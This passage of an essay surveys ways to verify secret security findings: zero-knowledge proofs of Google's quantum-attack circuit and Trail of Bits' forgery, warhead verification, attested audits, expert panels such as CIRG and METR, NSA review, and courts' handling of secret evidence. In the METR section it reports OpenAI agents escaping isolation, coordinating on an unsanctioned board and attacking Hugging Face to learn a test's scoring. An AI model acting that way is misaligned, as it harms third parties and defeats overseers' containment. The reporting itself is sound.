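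The vendor could still say that the flaw is trivial. The FFmpeg proof shows that some video file makes the program write outside its memory, but it does not show that an attacker could use this to take over a computer. A memory-error proof would look much the same for a harmless flaw as for a disastrous one. Mythos Preview later found a different flaw in FFmpeg that also made it write outside its memory, and Carlini and colleagues judged that flaw not critical because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

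### Google's proof about a quantum attack

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a result without publishing the method. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin payments and much of the web's traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one, but people who need to replace the cryptography want to know how large the computer would have to be.

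In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer could work out a Bitcoin user's private key from the public one using 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that account for most of the running time). Another version of their method uses 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates. They calculate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find the private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one.

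The researchers withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the quantum computer, because replacing the cryptography will take a long time and they did not want to help attackers in the meantime. But they also worried that an alarming estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. They therefore published a proof that they have a circuit for point addition, the step that Shor's algorithm repeats. The proof establishes that the circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates and gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. A second proof covers a circuit with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

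To make the proof, the researchers wrote an ordinary program that reads the secret circuit, hashes it, simulates it on the test inputs and counts the gates. They ran this program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof that a known program gave a known output on a hidden input. The proof is a few hundred bytes long. Anyone can check it without contacting Google, whereas checking a proof in Cheesecloth requires contact with the prover.

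The 9,024 tests are there to rule out a circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. Shor's algorithm still works well with an error rate of 1%, so a perfect circuit isn't necessary. The chance that a worse circuit would pass every test is at most:

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

The proof needs more tests than an ordinary safety test, where by Kaur's calculation 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a 1% rate. This is because someone who wanted to cheat could try millions of bad circuits in private and publish a proof for whichever one passed by luck. To prevent this, the program generates the test inputs from the circuit itself, so any change to the circuit produces new tests. With odds of 2⁻¹³⁰, a cheat would have practically no chance of finding a set that a bad circuit passes.

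Babbush and colleagues proved only the statement about point addition. The total for the whole attack comes from a published formula, which requires 28 point additions and some extra gates for looking up values in a table:

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

That is well within the 90 million they claimed. The nine-minute figure also depends on how fast future quantum hardware will be, which no proof about a circuit can establish.

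### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of an even better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit should have been impossible, but Google's verification software accepted the proof.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had found mistakes in the program Google used to test the circuit and had made no scientific discovery. One mistake left some gates uncounted, and another let the circuit perform operations that a real quantum computer cannot. The forged circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. According to Trail of Bits' *PoC for breaking Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, producing the false proof took about four hours on four high-end Nvidia chips.

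The cryptography worked as designed and correctly certified the program's output, but the program itself contained mistakes. Until Google corrected them, nobody could have told from the proof alone whether Google had a real circuit or had exploited those mistakes. Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected.

Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it. Anyone who wants to rely on a zero-knowledge proof in a dispute should do the same, and preferably give the other side a few weeks to attack the program before the proof is accepted. Babbush and colleagues also acknowledge that Google's proof relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind they warn about could forge it.

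### How long the secret lasted

Google's method stayed secret for about two months. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a complete design with working code. It needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The published design is better evidence for Google's estimate than the proof was, because other researchers can check it for errors.

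In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, explains that he had not expected the secret to survive the year because the team had described the most important technique in an earlier paper on a different problem. He now thinks zero-knowledge proofs are the wrong way to share such research, because announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and shows criminals and governments whom to threaten. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. "We should just publish openly," he concludes. When he wrote, a public challenge was already being set up because of Google's paper, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to make the same kind of circuit as small as possible.

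Gidney is persuasive about cryptography, where replacing a vulnerable system takes years and two months of secrecy helps very little. But two months could be enough to fix a jailbreak. Anthropic built a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, so a proof would have needed to keep the technique secret only that long. Gidney's point about attracting attention also matters less for jailbreaks, because many people are already looking for them. A biological method has no fix, so it would have to stay secret indefinitely, and his objections seem at least as strong there as in cryptography.

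### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms-control researchers worked on a physical version of this problem more than a decade ago. Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors may need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but the country that owns it will not let them learn how it is built. The usual proposal was an information barrier, a device that measures the object and displays only whether it passed. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make the equipment complicated and hard to certify. The owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors that nobody has rigged it to show a pass.

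One scheme for verifying nuclear warheads compares the inspected object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both. An array of detectors behind each object records the neutrons as bubbles. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles to cancel out the reference warhead's pattern. For example, if 1,200 neutrons would pass through the reference warhead at one spot, the owner loads 3,800 bubbles there, so the total after the test is 5,000. If the object matches the reference, every other spot also ends up at about 5,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If the object is a fake that lets through 2,000 neutrons at that spot, the total there is 5,800, and the inspectors can see that it doesn't match.

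The owner could try to cheat by loading one array to match the fake. The inspectors therefore choose at random which array goes behind which object, as Ben chose at random whether to swap the balls. Glaser (2015) calculates that the inspectors can be 50% confident after one round and 95% confident after five.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) tested the idea with computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a working demonstration in which detectors confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors have no electronics, which should make it harder for either side to hide something in them.

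The method shows only that the inspected warhead matches the reference warhead. If the reference is also a fake, every fake like it will pass, so the inspectors need some other reason to trust it, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile. Comparing a jailbroken model with a baseline raises the same problem, because cryptography can protect the comparison but cannot show that the baseline is sensible.

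### Sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof about a large AI model would need equations for every calculation the model makes. The two sides can instead run the test on a chip they both trust, which takes less computation. Some processors can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip hashes the program loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can then check which program produced the result, a process called attestation.

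*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks in a sealed environment that releases only the result. The auditor doesn't have to show the developer the test questions, and the developer doesn't have to give the auditor a copy of the model. The chip does the normal calculation once, with some added encryption, so this takes little extra computation compared with a zero-knowledge proof. The main expense in a dispute would probably be setting up a large model, with all its classifiers, on hardware that both sides accept.

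Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. The paper cites BadRAM, an attack published in 2024 that used about $10 of equipment to defeat the protection on some AMD server chips. The attacker generally needed physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if it tested its model in its own data centre. A finder should therefore ask for the test to take place somewhere else.

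Zero-knowledge proofs remove this dependence on the hardware. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer can prove a model's score on a public benchmark without revealing the model. A zkSNARK, like the one Google published, is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with its maker. The developer commits to the model's weights and then proves that a model with those weights gave the stated answers. South and colleagues demonstrated this on a range of real models, and the amount of computation needed varied between them.

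Companies are now trying zero-knowledge proofs on much larger models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the 2026 launch of a system called Attestable, which its makers tried on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters that anyone can download. They report a speed of 53 tokens, or pieces of words, per second on one Nvidia H100 chip for a text of 16,000 tokens. The proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes, and checking one takes less than a second.

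If the reported speed covers all the work, proving a 16,000-token exchange would take about five minutes, which would be remarkably fast. But noze points out that the makers didn't publish the total proving time or the memory required, and didn't name the proof system. So outsiders cannot check how secure it is. After what happened to Google's proof, nobody should settle a dispute with a system like this until experts trying to break it have examined the code.

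### A jailbreak claim, step by step

Take the invented university team and the company, who agree that the team's prompt works but not on how much it adds. They want to convince a government and the public without showing them the prompt. They could use sealed hardware as follows:

1. The two sides write a test program together. It contains 40 pieces of software with recently repaired flaws, and gives each model three attempts at each. An answer counts if it crashes the flawed copy and leaves the repaired copy running. An older public model serves as the baseline.
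2. The team publishes a commitment to its prompt. The company publishes one to the model, the classifiers and the settings.
3. Each side checks the chip's signed statement that the sealed environment is running the agreed program, then sends in its own files in encrypted form.
4. The program checks the files against the commitments, runs the tests, deletes the models' answers and signs the totals.
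5. The two sides publish the signed totals and the test program's code, and anyone can check the signature.

Suppose the new model finds 14 of the 40 flaws with the jailbreak and none without it, while the older model finds 12. Everyone can see that the jailbreak works and that the ratio is 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.2. They no longer have to take either side's word for the figures, as they did when Anthropic reported that weaker models could match Fable 5.

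The signature would still be valid if the company had loaded a safer model than the one its customers use. This gap is fairly easy to close. An outside tester could send the same harmless questions to both models and compare the answers, or the company could run its public service on attested hardware too.

The first step, choosing the tasks, still needs human judgement. Suppose the two sides had chosen 40 harder pieces of software, and the jailbroken model found six of the flaws while the older model found none. The ratio would be infinite instead of 1.2, for the same prompt and the same two models, and the chip would still sign that result. The choice of tasks left the same question open in Amazon's case.

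In biology, where a program cannot check the answers, the two sides could put an AI judge inside the sealed environment, but the signature would also certify the judge's mistakes. Alternatively, they could let a human expert read the answers.

Google had an easier problem because cryptographers broadly agree on how the number of qubits and gates relates to the danger. Nobody has a comparable formula for how dangerous a jailbreak is. Someone has to decide which 40 tasks resemble what a real attacker would attempt, and the people who know most about that may work for the developer or hold a security clearance.

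## Independent and security-cleared reviewers

When a program cannot check the evidence and the public cannot see it, a few experts can read it and report what they found. Readers then have to decide whether to believe the experts. This is easier than judging a jailbreak or a proof themselves, but they still need to know something about who the experts are and how they worked.

### What makes a verdict believable

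Katie Moussouris was well qualified to judge Amazon's report on Fable 5, but Anthropic had picked her, so officials could dismiss what she said. It helps if both sides choose the reviewers, or if someone with no interest in the result does. Finding experts who have no interests themselves is much harder, because the people who understand a subject best have usually built something in it, invested in it or advised the companies. A panel without them would lack expertise. They can at least declare their interests and serve alongside people with opposing ones.

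Even an honest reviewer's conclusions are limited by access and time. A reviewer can judge a company's reasoning from its report alone, but needs access to the model and its safeguards to find out what the report left out. Two days may be enough to rerun a jailbreak but not to find out how much more it lets a user do.

A reassuring verdict, like a clean test result, is weak evidence if the reviewer would have given it even for a serious finding. Suppose reviewers call 90% of minor findings minor but, because they need the company's goodwill, also call 45% of serious findings minor. A verdict of "minor" then only doubles the odds that the finding is minor.

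A company's veto over publication is a separate problem, because the company can suppress alarming reports even if the reviewers are completely honest, and outsiders never learn that a review took place. Announcing each review before it starts makes suppression harder, because people will ask what happened to it. Panel members should also be able to publish a dissent. The US biosecurity board reported its 12 to 6 split on Fouchier's flu paper along with the minority's reasons, so readers could see how close the question was.

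### Anthropic's lattice results

In November 2026, outside cryptographers reviewed mathematical results from an internal version of Claude before Anthropic published them. The results concerned lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. It hides a secret in a large set of equations that would be easy to solve, except that small random errors are added to them, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve them with those errors.

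Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, in which the equations follow a repeating pattern. The pattern makes keys smaller but might give an attacker something to exploit. Unstructured lattices lack this pattern and are less efficient. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of Anthropic's four papers gives a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems, while the other three support the security of lattice systems.

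Anthropic gave the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November. The group published its assessment on 30 November, the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack requires far more computing resources than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

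The reasoning depends on two numbers: n, the size of each structured block, and k, which measures how many blocks there are. Leaving out minor factors, the attack takes this many steps:

n^(c × log₂ n)

Here c stands for a quantity that grows with k. Both standards use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so the cost is:

256^(8c) = 2^(64c)

If c were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ operations, which a large quantum computer might be able to perform. But CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, on assumptions that favour the attacker. By this rough formula, c must then be more than 15. NIST meant the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as the AES-128 cipher, which has 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

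The attack still matters because the work it requires grows slowly with n. Doubling n roughly doubles the exponent for the older attacks, but for the new one, going from 256 to 512 raises it by only 27%, from 64c to 81c. Larger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The standards happen to avoid this problem because their stronger versions add more blocks and leave n at 256. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. If somebody reduced c to 2, the work required would fall to 2¹²⁸.

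The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old systems much more easily. It also recommended choosing the highest security level available, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and standardising more alternatives.

One reassuring part of the assessment depends on Anthropic's word that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against unstructured lattices. The reviewers could check the attack they were shown, but not how hard Claude had looked for others. CIRG seems to have recognized this problem, because it asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort went into each.

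### Who the reviewers were

CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The group is very well qualified on lattices and includes Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Phong Nguyen of Inria in Paris.

Some of them also had a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design the schemes behind both NIST standards. He and another member, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, were two of the three people who introduced Ring-LWE, one of the problems the new attack targets. They had reason to hope the attack was impractical, but they were also among the people most likely to notice if it wasn't. The recommendation to standardise alternatives is some evidence that the group was not merely defending its members' work.

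The group's procedures were less impressive than its membership. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group on X and then had to clarify that it was independent of the company. The group's website didn't explain how it chose what to review, how it would publish, or whether it had any formal authority. Its assessment doesn't name the members who read the results or the AI models the group used to help estimate the attack's cost, and it doesn't mention whether anyone disagreed.

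None of this mattered much, because the papers came out on the same day. Anyone who doubted CIRG could read them, and any mistake would quickly have embarrassed its members. Anthropic had also supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, so the reviewers could concentrate on what the results meant for real systems. Publication was safe because, much as with HAWK, nobody could use the attack against anything.

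The two-week embargo was less successful. People heard that something was coming but not what it was. Martin reports that rumours spread throughout, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a method that protects much of the web. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. Otto reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, told customers it knew of no immediate practical threat.

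CIRG's website listed a statement as "forthcoming" before the group had published anything, which probably added to the speculation. Adding a sentence on what the review did not cover, as Kobeissi did informally, would probably have calmed people without revealing the result.

### The findings that nobody published

In a joint statement on 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director) said that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

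The agencies didn't name the affected systems or say whether they meant Anthropic's papers. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery concerned algorithms other than those in Anthropic's papers, and was new and "valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had heard about it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had found it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

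On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

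| Date | Who | How serious | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Three US agencies | No immediate and widespread threat | Owners of sensitive networks should speed up at once |
| 2 December | Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | "It's a big deal" | Assume that RSA and elliptic curves are at risk |
| 3 December | NCSC | Valid, but no immediate threat | Keep the existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems |
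| 3 December | NIST | Confident in the post-quantum standards | Speed up aggressively |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | No immediate threat | Moving their own systems by mid-2027 |

These statements don't contradict each other, but someone running a hospital's computers could reasonably take them to mean anything from doing nothing new to starting work tonight. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Prince, whose company Cloudflare carries a large share of web traffic, had written that it "were briefed on something". He later told people simply to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found "not very clear". NIST (2026) expressed confidence after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic". These were apparently the lattice papers, which were not the ones people were worried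 about.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' attempts to work out the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted people to remove and guessed that the discovery was a way to attack common elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use for much smaller failures than other people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everyone was reading too much into the advice. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that Bitcoin, which relies on an elliptic curve, lost more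 than 20% of its value.

Valsorda may be wrong, but his method shows how hard this kind of secret is to keep. The government can't tell people what to replace without hinting at what is weak. It could have given vaguer advice, but then fewer people would have known what to do.

### Who checked the withheld findings

The NSA is almost certainly competent to assess these findings, and Whitehouse's confirmation is some further evidence because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But "valid" is unclear in the same way "verified" was in the Fable 5 dispute, since the NCSC may have worked through the mathematics itself or accepted the American assessment. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart and close partner, so it isn't a very independent second opinion. The companies agreed that the weaknesses were real, but they were reporting their own discoveries.

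As Soghoian understands it, outside experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and would lose access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk. They could be useful without revealing the method. In its most informative sentence about the lattice attack, CIRG estimated how much computation the attack would need, and a panel could publish the same kind of estimate here. A bank would act very differently if an attack took 2⁶⁰ steps than if it took 2¹¹⁰. The panel might have to leave out which algorithm it meant, but after the NSA's guidance, that omission would protect rather little.

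If the attack were practical, the companies could prove it without any reviewers. Cryptographers have long published challenge keys for anyone to break, and a company could publish the answer to a hard one without revealing its method, although doing so would immediately confirm people's fears. This would not work for a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves it infeasible, so someone would have to read the mathematics.

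### METR's reviews

METR, the evaluator that got much higher scores from Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic had, also reads material that companies don't publish. In October 2025, Anthropic released a redacted report on the risk that its models would sabotage the work people gave them. METR read the full version and could comment on whether the redactions were justified. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument.

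Having a reviewer check the redactions is useful and takes little work. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the weakest step in the reasoning. A reviewer who has read the passage can tell them which it is without revealing anything else. For this to work, the company has to let the reviewer object publicly to specific redactions.

When METR reviewed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it closer access on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve what METR published. METR could see the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR disclosed the condition and pointed out that it had not applied to its other reports. Readers can therefore take the condition into account, but they can't judge how much it affected the report, because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI asked for changes. A narrower condition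 would let the company remove specific confidential facts, with each removal marked, but give it no say over the conclusions.

In August 2026, METR investigated an incident from the month before, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test awarded points. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, so their publication is some evidence that METR was free to publish what it found.

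METR called the investigation brief. The agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records, and an outsider in METR's position depends heavily on the company. If a company leaves out some logs, by accident or otherwise, the investigator has few ways to notice. The law lets aircraft investigators seize the flight recorder, but METR has no such power and works by invitation, so a company that dislikes one report can refuse another investigation.

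### Nuclear testing that the developer can't see

With nuclear weapons, the government holds the secrets and the AI developer lacks access to them, which is the reverse of the usual situation. US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has seen it. A company's uncleared staff therefore can't look up whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct.

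Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. Its specialists question the models and judge the answers. Anthropic has said that it receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the NNSA and doesn't publish the results. The company may learn that a model is more dangerous than the last one without learning which answer was dangerous or why.

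The NNSA used secret knowledge to write a list of signs that separate worrying questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers use it. Anthropic generated artificial questions from the list and trained a classifier on them. In August 2025, it reported that the classifier had caught nearly 95% of the weapons questions in a test and had not flagged any of the harmless ones. Real conversations are messier, and Anthropic found that news about the Middle East led to false alarms in them.

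So far the NNSA and Anthropic have wanted the same thing. If the NNSA concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed, the company couldn't make its case by showing that the model's answer was wrong or that a student could find it in a library. An agency like this will also tend towards caution, because people would blame it for a leaked bomb design but hardly notice if the classifier refused a physics student. A security-cleared expert acting for the developer could test the agency's reasoning, much as some courts use special advocates, who are lawyers allowed to read secret evidence.

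The public sees even less than the developer does. Most of what people know about the NNSA's work comes from Anthropic, as is also true of the Commerce Department's testing of Fable 5's safeguards.

### The 1981 scheme

The NSA has tried to review cryptography research from outside the government before. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish on cryptography, which had been almost entirely a government subject. In 1978, the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a less contentious approach, and the American Council on Education, a university association, set up a study group.

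The group proposed a voluntary trial in 1981. Authors would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication, and the agency would reply promptly. If it wanted changes, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could ask for advice from a committee of five people with security clearances. The NSA's director would choose two of them, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names that the university association put forward. Authors could publish even if the agency still objected.

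Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that even voluntary review would discourage research, and that the NSA had not shown that publication did any harm. The agency could hardly show such harm without revealing what it knew.

Some researchers submitted their papers and others ignored the scheme. It had no way to deal with authors who refused or papers that leaked. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a campaigner for open cryptography, who put it on the internet.

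Officials have also tried to classify work they didn't control. In 1987, the US Patent Office put a secrecy order on a practical use of zero-knowledge proofs invented by three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who had already lectured about it in several countries. The order in effect forbade them to discuss their own work. The government withdrew it within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

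### What the NSA is reportedly considering

The plans that two unnamed people described to Reuters in December 2026 go much further than the 1981 scheme. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, the NSA may require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. It also wants a first look at any significant code-breaking result involving AI, and limits on what commercial customers can get models to do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. One source said Anthropic has done so since October.

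Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The NSA did not comment. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The reports don't mention an equivalent of the 1981 committee, or any right to publish after a disagreement.

There is a serious case for the NSA's involvement. Replacing a cryptographic system takes years, and adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so publishing an attack too early could do irreversible harm. The companies are also attractive targets for spies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, Alspach (2026) relays an Axios report that officials fear China could steal the research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what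 when", although a company that relies on official goodwill might say so whatever it believed.

The NSA has one good precedent in the design of a cipher called DES. In 1974, IBM researchers working on the cipher discovered a powerful new method of attack. They strengthened DES against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Outside researchers did not publish it until 1990. During those years, banks using DES were protected from that attack, but people designing other ciphers didn't know to defend against it, and some of their ciphers turned out to be easy to break.

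Nobody should now count on secrecy lasting 16 years. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months, and Google's quantum circuit stayed secret for only about two months. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, while cooperating with the government, cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

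The objection to the NSA as a reviewer is that it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A weakness in widely used cryptography endangers the systems it protects but also helps it break into others. Wheatley quotes Soghoian as saying, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the agency influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers. Whoever chose its constants could have predicted its supposedly random output. NIST withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked agency documents in 2013.

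Castro's other example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device for which the government would have held spare keys. Matt Blaze, an outside researcher, found a flaw in it that government designers had missed, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the plan. Blaze could do this because he was free to examine the chip and publish the result, and a clearance rule for AI-assisted work might have stopped him.

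Results can still be published if the NSA sees them first. In the lattice case, Anthropic gave its results to the government and to outside cryptographers, and published them two weeks after the cryptographers got them. A fixed deadline would give the government time to warn the people who run important systems and to argue for a longer delay. Without a deadline, the NSA could keep a useful weakness to itself indefinitely without anyone outside knowing.

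Requiring clearances would do more damage than a first look, because it would limit who can be a reviewer. The US government normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. At least five of CIRG's 21 members work at institutions outside the United States, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France, and AI companies employ foreign experts too. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

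The government can also revoke a reviewer's clearance. A reviewer who disagrees with the agency may lose both the job and access to the evidence, which gives the public one more reason to doubt the reviewers who agree with the agency.

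## How courts handle secret evidence

An agency can ignore a reviewer's conclusion more easily than a judge's ruling, because a judge can cancel a government order or make officials choose between showing their evidence and losing the case. Courts have handled secret evidence for decades, mostly in cases about spies, terrorism suspects and foreign companies. Their procedures differ in who sees the evidence, what the affected party learns about it, and what happens if the government refuses to disclose it.

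### Criminal trials in the United States

In the 1970s, defendants in American spy cases sometimes threatened to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges, a tactic known as graymail. In the *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980), the U.S. Congress gave judges a way to rule on each secret before the trial starts:

1. Prosecutors normally have to give the defence any evidence that would help it. The judge can let them delete classified details, or replace a document with a summary or an admission. Prosecutors can explain their reasons to the judge alone.
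2. The defence must give notice of any classified information it expects to reveal, usually at least 30 days before the trial. If it doesn't, the judge can forbid it to use the information.
3. Prosecutors can ask for a hearing on whether the information is relevant and admissible. If the Attorney General certifies that an open hearing might reveal secrets, the judge closes it. The judge must give written reasons for the ruling on each item.
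4. If the judge rules that the defence may use an item, prosecutors can offer a summary or an admission instead. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If no substitute is good enough, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the charges, unless a lesser penalty would serve justice better. The judge might drop only some of the charges, exclude a witness's testimony, or decide the disputed point against the government.

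Suppose prosecutors charge a man with illegally exporting a machine, and he says that an intelligence officer asked him to do it. A classified cable proves that the officer did, but it also names an informant. An admission that "a US officer asked the defendant to ship the machine" would establish the fact he needs without naming the informant. A summary stating only that US officials knew about the shipment would not establish it, because they could have known without asking him to ship the machine.

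Defence lawyers with security clearances can usually read the classified material, though a court order may stop them from sharing it with their client. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* explains that the Act doesn't change anyone's substantive rights, so keeping a secret mostly harms the government's case rather than the defendant's. In 1989, a judge dismissed the charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, because the Attorney General would not release information that the judge thought Fernandez needed for his defence.

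The Act also shows that courts can handle secret evidence quickly. If prosecutors appeal during a trial, the appeals court must hear the argument within four days and rule within four days after that.

### Closed hearings in Britain

Tomkins's *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* describes how British courts handle secrets in civil cases. The traditional method is public interest immunity, in which a judge weighs the harm from disclosing a document against the harm to justice from withholding it. If the judge withholds the document, neither side can use it. Ministers complained that this forced them to settle claims they could have defended, such as those of former Guantánamo Bay detainees, settled in 2010.

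The UK's *Justice and Security Act 2013* lets civil courts hear secret evidence in a closed material procedure. A judge can allow one if a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security and a closed hearing would help the court decide the case fairly and effectively. The judge can then read and rely on the secret documents. The judge must let the government withhold any document whose disclosure would damage national security, unless human rights law requires more disclosure. The judge must also consider ordering a summary of what is withheld. If the government refuses to disclose material the judge has ordered it to, the judge can stop it from relying on that material or make it concede a point.

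The other party, its own lawyers and the public must leave the closed hearing. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer appointed by a government law officer, stays to represent the excluded party's interests. The advocate argues that the government should disclose more and challenges the evidence that remains secret.

Before seeing the secret material, the advocate can talk freely to the client and the client's lawyers. Afterwards, the advocate needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with them. The client can still write to the advocate, who can do little more than acknowledge the letter. An advocate who wants to ask the client a question has to submit it to the judge, and the government can read it and object. The advocate may therefore have to reveal a line of argument to the government to find out whether it is any good.

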